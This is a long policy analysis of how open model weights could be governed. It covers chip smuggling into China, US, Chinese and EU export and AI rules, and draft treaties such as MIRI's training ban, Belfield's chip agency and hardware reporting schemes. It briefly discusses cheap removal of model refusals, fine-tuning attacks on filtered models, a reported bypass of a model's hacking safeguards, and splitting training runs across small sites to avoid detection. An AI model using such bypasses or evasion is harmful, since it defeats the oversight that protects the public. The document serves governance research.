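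Someone who wanted to hide a 10²⁶ FLOP run could split the 111,000 chips among 50 sites. Each would hold about 2,200 chips and draw roughly 3 megawatts, like many ordinary small data centres. Satellite images and electricity records would be of little use. But the operator would still have to obtain 111,000 chips, so a register of chip sales could reveal a run that a search for large buildings missed. As the compute needed for a given ability fell, the register would have to include smaller and smaller purchases.

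### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the most direct way around such a register. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up the network that Gomes describes, which had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China through Hao Global, the Texas company at the centre of the case. At $25,000 each, those would be worth about $44 million.

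Larger cases have followed. American prosecutors have charged several people connected to the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Reporters have found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Courts had not tested either allegation when Epoch published its estimate.

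Epoch's researchers estimated the total smuggled in two ways. First they added up the publicly alleged diversions, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusted for false claims and for undetected smuggling, assuming that authorities and reporters detect about a quarter of it (plausible range 10% to 80%). Then they multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the amount each probably sells. Combining the two methods gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had earlier estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

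Trade records fit these figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

If the 660,000 figure is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute and about 3% of the world's. China's total would then be roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI's alone. Export controls have therefore kept China short of chips despite heavy smuggling. But smuggling on this scale would defeat a treaty that relied on nobody having enough chips for a secret run, since 660,000 H100s could do six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time, each lasting a month. A developer would first have to gather the chips, though, because many were sold in small lots.

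Besides smuggling, chips reach China through resale by third parties outside the country and weak screening of overseas chip factories, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit. A treaty body could trace a rented chip more easily than a smuggled one if the country hosting it took part in the treaty.

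### Chinese chips

China can already train large models on chips that no foreign government controls. By 2025 Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra, one of the models on Epoch's list, with its own Ascend chips. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, but in theory it is enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six weeks. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so the run would probably take longer in practice.

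Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 for Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. China's leading AI companies have less money for such costs, since the top six earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. China will therefore probably remain behind in total compute for years but still be able to train models that are dangerous by today's standards.

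### Ability gained by running a model longer

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or tries many times. K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. At $46 an attempt, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, the 20 attempts would cost $920. Repeated attempts work only when the attacker can tell which one succeeded and the failures don't alert anyone.

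More inference also makes the size of a training run a weaker sign of what a model can do. Epoch could not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra inference raised their scores. A treaty body that judged capability by training compute might approve a model as too small to be dangerous, and users could then get much better results from it by running it longer.

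*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that training will become a commodity and that inference will be AI's main cost and the main area of strategic competition. OpenAI's spending doesn't yet support this, since research and training still took about half of its compute in 2025. But inference capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times.

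An agreement could cover inference by limiting how many chips anyone may use for a single purpose. To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to monitor the data centres that serve ordinary customers, where they would again struggle to tell harmless work from harmful work.

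## What governments have done about model weights

Since 2024 the United States, China and the European Union have written rules that affect model weights. Most apply to weights that a developer still holds, to access through a hosted service, or to rented chips. No government has tried to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### American policy in 2024 and 2025

In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a study of models whose weights anyone can get. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration carried it out and published its report in 2024. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, one part of that report, compares three policies. The government could restrict publication, monitor the models and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness. Restriction could mean a ban on wide distribution, export controls, government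 review before release, or a staged release in which the developer widens access while watching for harm.

NTIA thought restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from people who wanted to make weapons. But investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules, and the risk would remain if other countries able to build such models kept publishing them. A size limit could also miss some harm, since people make synthetic images of child sexual abuse with models well below 10 billion weights, the size at which the government's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" began. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts had held in the encryption cases that it protects source code.

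The agency recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models then available or to rule out restrictions on later ones.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put some weights under export control for the first time. A new control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would cost about $160 million at the rental prices used earlier. Gomes points out that the rule excluded published weights, which left most open development uncontrolled. It also excluded closed models weaker than the strongest published one, so each stronger open release would have reduced what the rule covered. For many countries, a company would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to a foreign partner, but not to publish them.

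The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Many accounts date the rule's withdrawal to that month, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government never enforced this rule, the only American one written specifically for weights, so it provides no evidence about whether such controls work.

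### The order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were now under export control. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order applied to every location outside the United States and to all foreigners inside it. That included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Khawam explains that the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide the same day.

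The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

It was unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers, not the file. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The courts had no time to consider the question. The Commerce Department had revoked the order by 6 July, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government agency, 深圳市商务发展促进中心.

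This is the best evidence so far that a government can cut off a hosted model within hours. After Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights six weeks later, no letter to the company could have cut off access to that model. The order against the hosted model was aimed at foreigners but shut out Americans too. A treaty that relied on cutting off hosted access would need companies to know who their customers were before an emergency.

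### American pressure on Chinese open models

The United States can test Chinese open models but has no authority to delay their release. American and British testers examined K3 before its weights were public and could warn defenders what to expect, but the decision to publish was Moonshot's. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

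In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. According to Tech Policy Press, administration officials also hinted at export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lawfare counted more than 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Google signed, although both sell closed models. Anthropic is not on the list.

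The signatories concede much of the objection to the treaty precedents, writing that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and a few closed systems would become single points of failure. They ask the government to help researchers and start-ups get computing power, and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that becomes more valuable when models are free, so the letter also serves their commercial interests.

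Tech Policy Press, one of the campaign's critics, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but says this doesn't exempt their developers from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. For open models, that duty would have to apply mainly before release.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues that open models discourage companies from investing in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that if frontier models are as valuable as Ball thinks, customers will keep paying for them. If free models did drive some companies out of frontier training, the remaining few would be easier to regulate under a treaty.

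By November, American officials had taken no punitive action against a Chinese AI company. They were considering whether to require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. The company said it used only a few Chinese models, all hosted by approved American providers.

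A joint report by two Republican House committee chairmen, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), finds that Chinese open models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen recommended banning the models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security already keeps DeepSeek off the systems of civilian agencies.

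The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. The comparison fits the economics better than the technology. Officials can find a Huawei base station on a tower, but a Chinese model may be running inside an American product under another name. For example, the company behind the Cursor coding tool built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's. The government can enforce a ban on Chinese models on computers it owns or pays for, but that would not affect copies elsewhere.

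### The rule on renting chips

Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but until late 2026 they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. In October 2023 BIS barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but the rule did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that bought chips and sold computing time to a Chinese customer. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for chips rose in countries near China as a result.

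BIS closed much of this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will give a restricted company more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

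The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100s. If those chips averaged 35% of peak speed, as assumed earlier, they would do about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and need 12 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule could therefore stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model on rented American chips, but it would not prevent the company from using a finished one, since 750 H100s could run more than 20 copies of Kimi K3.

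BIS counts the chips in separate data centres together if the centres share a workload, so splitting one training run among several small sites would not avoid the limit if the split were detected. But ten unconnected sites could each run copies of a finished model without exceeding the limit.

The rule also makes data centres responsible for knowing their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips installed years ago if the owner starts renting them to a restricted company. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, that is a warning sign the exporter must resolve before shipping. Operators who already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content. It now requires licences for advanced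 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will receive them.

WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress had not passed it. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, although it had given the industry little reason to think so. Much of the new rule's effect will depend on foreign data centres, because BIS relies on them to find out who their customers are.

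### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the list that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. National Law Review (2026) explains that a large model would fall under the licensing rules if it met any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute.
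- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

The controls would cover the weights, source code, architecture and training methods. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute test would not yet cover any of them. ChinaTalk also reports that only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters. Developers choose the number of parameters, so they could stay just below that threshold. The ranking test is the broadest and vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and counts measures such as the volume of use. A cheap, popular model could qualify without being especially capable.

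The draft treats the same model differently depending on how it leaves China.

| What the Chinese company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| **Sells access to a listed model through an app or interface** | No technology-export licence |
| **Publishes a listed model's weights for the first time** | Automatic licence |
| **Runs a listed model on its own servers abroad** | Automatic licence, if officials consider the risk controllable |
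| **Gives a listed model's weights to a foreign customer** | Ordinary export licence |
| **Exports a service model trained on "core data"** | Prohibited |

China's draft export controls would exempt technology that is already public. "Core data" means data whose leak could do especially serious damage to the country. The draft would also ban the export of certain AI tools for writing malicious code, and of AI agents built for defence or core government systems. The commerce ministry said that criminals or other non-state groups could use such hacking tools against critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

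A Chinese company would thus face more scrutiny for giving weights to one known customer than for giving them to everyone. This makes more sense if Beijing wants to protect commercial secrets and bargaining power while open models win users abroad than if its main aim is to keep capable models out of dangerous hands. Automatic licences would not apply to prohibited technologies, however. If the ministries adopt the draft, China will have forbidden companies to publish some narrow kinds of AI technology on the ground that they are dangerous.

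The effect of "automatic" licensing depends largely on how quickly licences are issued. The ministry said that companies could export almost as soon as they reported. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences, and that automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. He thinks the ministries' priority is to monitor open releases, not to obstruct them, but that they have given themselves a way to delay or block a release later.

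Under the part of the announcement that already applies, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance since 16 October. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to a state media account quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration does not seem to have delayed them. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to release large models before the rules become final, so the exemption for public technology may even speed up publication.

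The comment period closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal, so the licences and prohibitions had not yet taken effect.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union regulates sales within its market instead of exports. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers who publish weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still respect copyright and summarise their training data.

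The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if the weights are public. The threshold is a tenth of the Chinese and former American ones, and several existing open models exceed it.

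The act offers less protection once somebody modifies a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only after using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model at the threshold, that much compute would cost about $5 million, while removing a model's refusals costs far less. The guidelines therefore exempt small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but also most people who remove safeguards.

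The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, such an order could remove the listing but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues argue more generally that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

### The US–China dialogue and the Shanghai organisation

American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI risks. Reuters reported that after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. As far as press accounts show, neither government has said that open-weight models are on the agenda.

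The United States and China would have some common ground if they discussed model weights. When the Chinese commerce ministry explained Announcement 48, it said it wanted to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it, in a statement reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). ChinaTalk notes that China's compute test uses the same threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, as Biden's 2023 order on AI, the Diffusion Rule and a California law. A shared threshold makes an agreement easier to draft, but this one would for now apply only to American models, and China would have little reason to accept a lower one.

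China has also been building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general present, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. China's commerce ministry has promised members easier access to Chinese technology for sharing and training.

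The promise resembles the civilian help that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members, except that it doesn't seem to require restraint in return. It is also less valuable than an offer of nuclear technology, because anyone can already download the published models. Japan's Rakuten built its largest model on DeepSeek's, and Singapore's national model uses Qwen. China could make membership more valuable by publishing less and reserving its best models for members, which the export rules would allow.

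### Two readings of these measures

People who think open weights make treaty precedents a poor guide can point to the exemptions. The United States in 2025 and China in 2026 exempted published weights, and the EU's power to recall a model cannot reach the copies. The exemptions also weaken the controls on unpublished weights, because a developer can avoid an ordinary licence by publishing. On this reading, governments with large budgets and strong security concerns examined the problem and accepted that they could not control files in circulation.

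Defenders of the treaty comparison can point to the steps that governments did regulate. The US government cut off two hosted models in a day and then restricted chip rentals. China required companies to register before publishing. The EU imposed obligations on developers of the largest models, open or closed. Each measure applies to a company or data centre that officials can identify, and none requires them to find copies of the weights.

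Neither reading fully fits the evidence. The exemptions are weak evidence that governments *cannot* control publication, because governments had other reasons not to try. China wants its open models to spread, and the United States feared losing researchers and customers to countries with looser rules. The controls are equally weak evidence that the reply works, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic within four weeks, and the rule on rented chips had barely taken effect by December. It would be a better test if China adopted its draft and its commerce ministry refused a licence to a company that wanted to publish a frontier model.

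## Draft agreements and how they would treat copied weights

No government has signed an agreement that limits AI training or the publication of weights, but researchers have sketched several, and one team has written most of the legal text for its proposal. None of these researchers claims to have a way to recall published weights. They propose controlling the size of training runs, the sale of chips, what the chips can do, or publication itself.

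### A ban on large training runs

The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. MIRI began moving from technical research towards policy in 2023 (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). It fears that AI much more capable than people at every mental task could cause human extinction. Its draft would stop anyone from building such a system, possibly for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium.

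The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. It would set three limits on training:

| Size of run | Rule | Cost | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Above 10²² FLOP** | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance | $5,600 | 7 days |
| **Above 10²³ FLOP** | Banned, if it is further training of an existing model | $56,000 | 73 days |
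| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned | $560,000 | 2 years |

The times are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, roughly three times the speed assumed earlier for larger runs. The costs are based on a price of $2 per chip-hour.

Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to confirm what the chips had done. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would hinder training more than inference because training needs chips to exchange far more data. Scher and colleagues cite earlier studies for this approach of finding existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use.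 One is a July 2025 report on verification from the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative.

Members could also request challenge inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site. But the United States and China would both have to approve each request, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the chemical convention, blocking an inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council. To check each other, the two powers would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

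#### Why the limits are so low

The ban on new models starts at a five-hundredth of the compute that trained Grok 4. It would have made DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, illegal. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous either, Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they expect current methods to produce harmless models.

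The limit also has to be too high for uninspected chips to reach in a practical amount of time. Someone with 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which the team considers impractical enough. The same chips would reach the limit on further training in 73 days, so that limit is easier to break.

Better training methods would use up the remaining margin. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, in less than six years 10²⁴ FLOP will be enough to train a model as capable as Grok 4. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years' progress at that rate.

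The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, along with work on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and monitor where they work. They cite as precedent American nuclear weapons law, which since 1946 has treated some information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because computer scientists have published their methods for decades.

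#### What the draft does about published weights

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open. They concede that nobody can stop people from using these models and try only to prevent large modifications. Any further training of a model made before the agreement would count towards the 10²³ FLOP limit.

That limit would restrict a well-funded attacker. OpenAI assumed a budget of at least $1 million when it tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become, enough to buy about 18 times the permitted amount of training. But the limit would not restrict attacks that need less compute. The fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models took about 34 chip-hours, while the draft lets anyone use about 2,800 without approval. Removing refusals usually takes even less compute.

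The chip rule would bring some use of the largest open models under inspection, because it counts memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, and Kimi K3's published weights take up 1,560 GB. Anyone running K3 entirely on AI chips would need a declared site, unless they compressed it to the 950 GB estimated earlier. Most open models are far smaller. Inspectors would also be looking for forbidden training, not checking whether users were asking the models harmful questions.

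The draft would fail against a public model that was already dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues say governments would then have to control inference too, which would be more invasive, so they want to stop before anyone trains such a model. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. Open models have improved considerably since then, and a model needs much less ability to help with a pathogen or a cyberattack.

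### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

Belfield proposes two institutions that would allow frontier training under supervision. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries followed them and help spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes exports of nuclear material conditional on IAEA safeguards in the same way. Because chips go out of date within a few years, a country that stopped complying would fall behind even if it kept its existing chips.

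Chips would take the place of uranium in the agency's accounts. Each would have a unique number, and companies would report every sale and transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks this could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. An inspector would calculate how many chips a data centre should hold from its opening stock, deliveries, transfers and certified disposals, then check that they are there. This is simpler than measuring plutonium in a processing plant, because an inspector can count chips exactly and read their numbers.

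Inspectors could check a random sample of the registered chips rather than all of them. If owners had secretly diverted 1% of the chips, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. If they had diverted only 0.1%, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The last registered owner of a missing chip would be responsible for it. Inspectors could also check some chips' locations remotely by sending a chip a coded request and timing the reply, which takes longer from farther away.

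The accounts would show how much computing power each country had. But the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, so the agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, the equivalent of the IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235.

Belfield accepts the critics' point that a trained model is intangible, but replies that training one is a tangible process. He would also let regulators decide, after independent tests, whether a company could release a high-risk model. If this rule covered open release, a member state could stop a dangerous model before its weights became public. His plan has no way to deal with copies already circulating.

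The more immediate weakness is membership. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and fear of espionage. Without China, the agency would have no authority over several leading publishers of open-weight models. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and notes that the IAEA agreed on its standard inspection rules thirteen years after it was founded.

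### What a chip could report

Inspectors could do less if the chips reported on themselves. Gomes describes a proposal called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), which would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how its owner uses it. Adapted to a treaty on training, it could work like this:

1. The second processor counts the operations the chip performs during a training run.
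2. It writes the total and the chip's identity into a record, and signs the record with a code that outsiders can check but cannot forge.
3. Software combines the records from all the chips in the run into one statement, such as "this model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP".
4. The treaty body checks the signatures. It learns whether the developer kept to the limit, but does not see the weights or the training data.
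5. If the owner breaks the rules or stops reporting, the chip slows down or its licence expires.

The licence could work offline, which would suit military sites, and an official could renew it in person. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest related controls, including chips that stop after a set number of operations and chips that can connect only to a fixed group of other chips.

Counting operations on a chip cannot show whether a hospital or a criminal is running the same open model, and removing a model's refusals takes too little compute to stand out in such a count. A chip could compare a file with a list of banned models, but changing a single weight would give the file a different digital fingerprint.

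In addition to logging and regular reports, Gomes proposes that chips run the most capable models only as approved copies tied to particular hardware. This rule would amount to a ban on open frontier models, at least on chips that enforced it, because a developer could hardly publish weights that would run only as approved copies. Gomes nevertheless presents his rules as compatible with openness and says they would not restrict how anyone deploys a model.

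#### Chips already sold

Gomes would accept a transition in which existing chips go unmonitored, because new ones will soon outnumber them. If the world's computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, existing chips would make up 38% of it after one year and 6% after three.

Scher and colleagues reject Gomes's argument because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 111,000 H100-equivalents for a month, so someone who gathered about half a percent of those chips could still do one. Scher and colleagues are therefore right about training runs of this size, but Gomes's argument works better for dangers that grow with total use.

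The hardware is not ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think governments could then add them to existing chips within one to two years, but only if they already knew where the chips were. Most existing secure hardware protects ordinary processors, and graphics chips ran AI models about 12 times faster than ordinary processors in tests that Gomes cites.

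#### The civil-liberties objection

A government with the power to shut down dangerous training runs could also use it against a newspaper's computers or a rival company's. Gomes cites researcher Jai Vipra's warning that governments could monitor and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, and that surveillance tools tend to be used beyond their original purpose. Even friendly countries might refuse to buy chips that Washington could disable.

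Gomes suggests four protections:

- Several governments would have to approve any shutdown. Some nuclear weapons already need codes from more than one person.
- Independent auditors could inspect a permanent record of every action.
- The rules would expire unless governments renewed them.
- Civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body.

Requiring several governments to agree before switching off chips would stop any one of them from abusing this power, but it would also let one government block action in an emergency. If the United States and China each held a veto, neither could switch off the other's chips. The system would then work mainly against weaker countries, which would have good reason to object.

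### Agreements on open models themselves

Some proposals deal directly with publication. Governments could agree on tests for every strong open model, a level of dangerous ability above which nobody may publish a model, and duties for sites that host model files.

#### Tests before release

Rival governments can test a published model themselves, but by then it cannot be withdrawn. Developers of open models still have a stronger reason to report honestly than developers of closed ones, because outsiders would soon expose a false result.

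Stronger protection would require a developer of open models to let foreign testers examine the weights before publication. Such a developer might accept this more readily than a closed developer would, because it plans to publish the weights within weeks anyway.

#### Duties on hosting sites

A treaty could require Hugging Face and similar sites to list strong models only if they have passed the tests, and to remove banned ones. It could place similar duties on cloud companies that run open models for customers. Gomes would also make commercial distributors legally responsible for foreseeable harm. He points to a 2024 European Union directive that treats software as a product, so a company that sells it can be liable for defects even if it was not careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This exemption may cover many people who upload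 modified models.

Sites could automatically search for exact copies of a banned model, as they do for known abuse images, but compressing or fine-tuning the model would defeat a simple comparison. The methods Casper and colleagues describe for tracing a model's family tree from its weights might find altered versions. Hosting duties would probably work better against large models than small ones, which anyone could pass on privately. At 100 megabits a second, K3 takes about 35 hours to download, while a 10 GB model takes 13 minutes.

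#### Whether bans push use out of sight

Gomes's main objection to restricting open weights is that people would turn to unofficial copies, foreign hosts and smuggled chips, where nobody can monitor them. He cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their staff were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. This shows that people break such rules when the tools are useful, but office workers using a prohibited chatbot don't have to evade the police, so the survey is weak evidence of how many people would seek out a model banned by law.

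Britain's blocking of pirate sites is better evidence, since it moved users to legal services only when it covered many sites at once. Gomes similarly expects governments to be able to observe more use if they offer cheap, monitored access alongside any restriction.

Poorer countries would need such an offer most. In research that Gomes cites, only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those countries had centres offering the graphics chips that AI uses. Small open models that run on ordinary servers give the other countries one of their few ways to adapt AI without sending their data abroad. A treaty that restricted open models without replacing them would give these governments little reason to join.

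### A model from outside the agreement

Suppose a country outside the agreement has a company four months behind the frontier. The company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the largest known Chinese runs. At the more cautious speed assumed earlier for large runs, the training takes about 7,400 H100s for three months and costs $32 million. The company then publishes a large version the size of K3 and a small one that fits on a home graphics card.

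| Design | Would members notice? | Could they prevent publication? | What would they delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI draft** | Probably, during training | Only by denying chips early or using force | The company's next model |
| **Belfield's chip agreement** | Perhaps, if registered chips go missing | Not if the country has enough chips | Later models, as the chips age |
| **Reporting by chips** | Only if the chips are new | Only if the chips are new | Little until old chips wear out |
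| **Joint tests and hosting duties** | Yes, on publication day | No | Use by casual users |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s but are unsure whether agencies can find those with 1,000. A site with 7,400 H100s is near the lower end of what they could expect to find. The company would need only about one in 3,000 of the world's existing chips, so it could easily avoid controls built into new ones.

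Cutting the country off from chips would have more effect on its later models. At the frontier, training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make it three times as effective, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. A company four months behind would therefore have about 40% of the leaders' effective compute. If it got no more chips but its methods kept improving at the same rate, it would match today's frontier in ten months instead of four. It would match a frontier model released a year from now about 27 months after that release. Smuggling, domestically made chips and distillation would shorten these delays, and the country could still publish everything it trained.

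The MIRI draft would change this calculation because its members would stop advancing, so the outside company would catch up in less than a year and then overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, they estimate it would take perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

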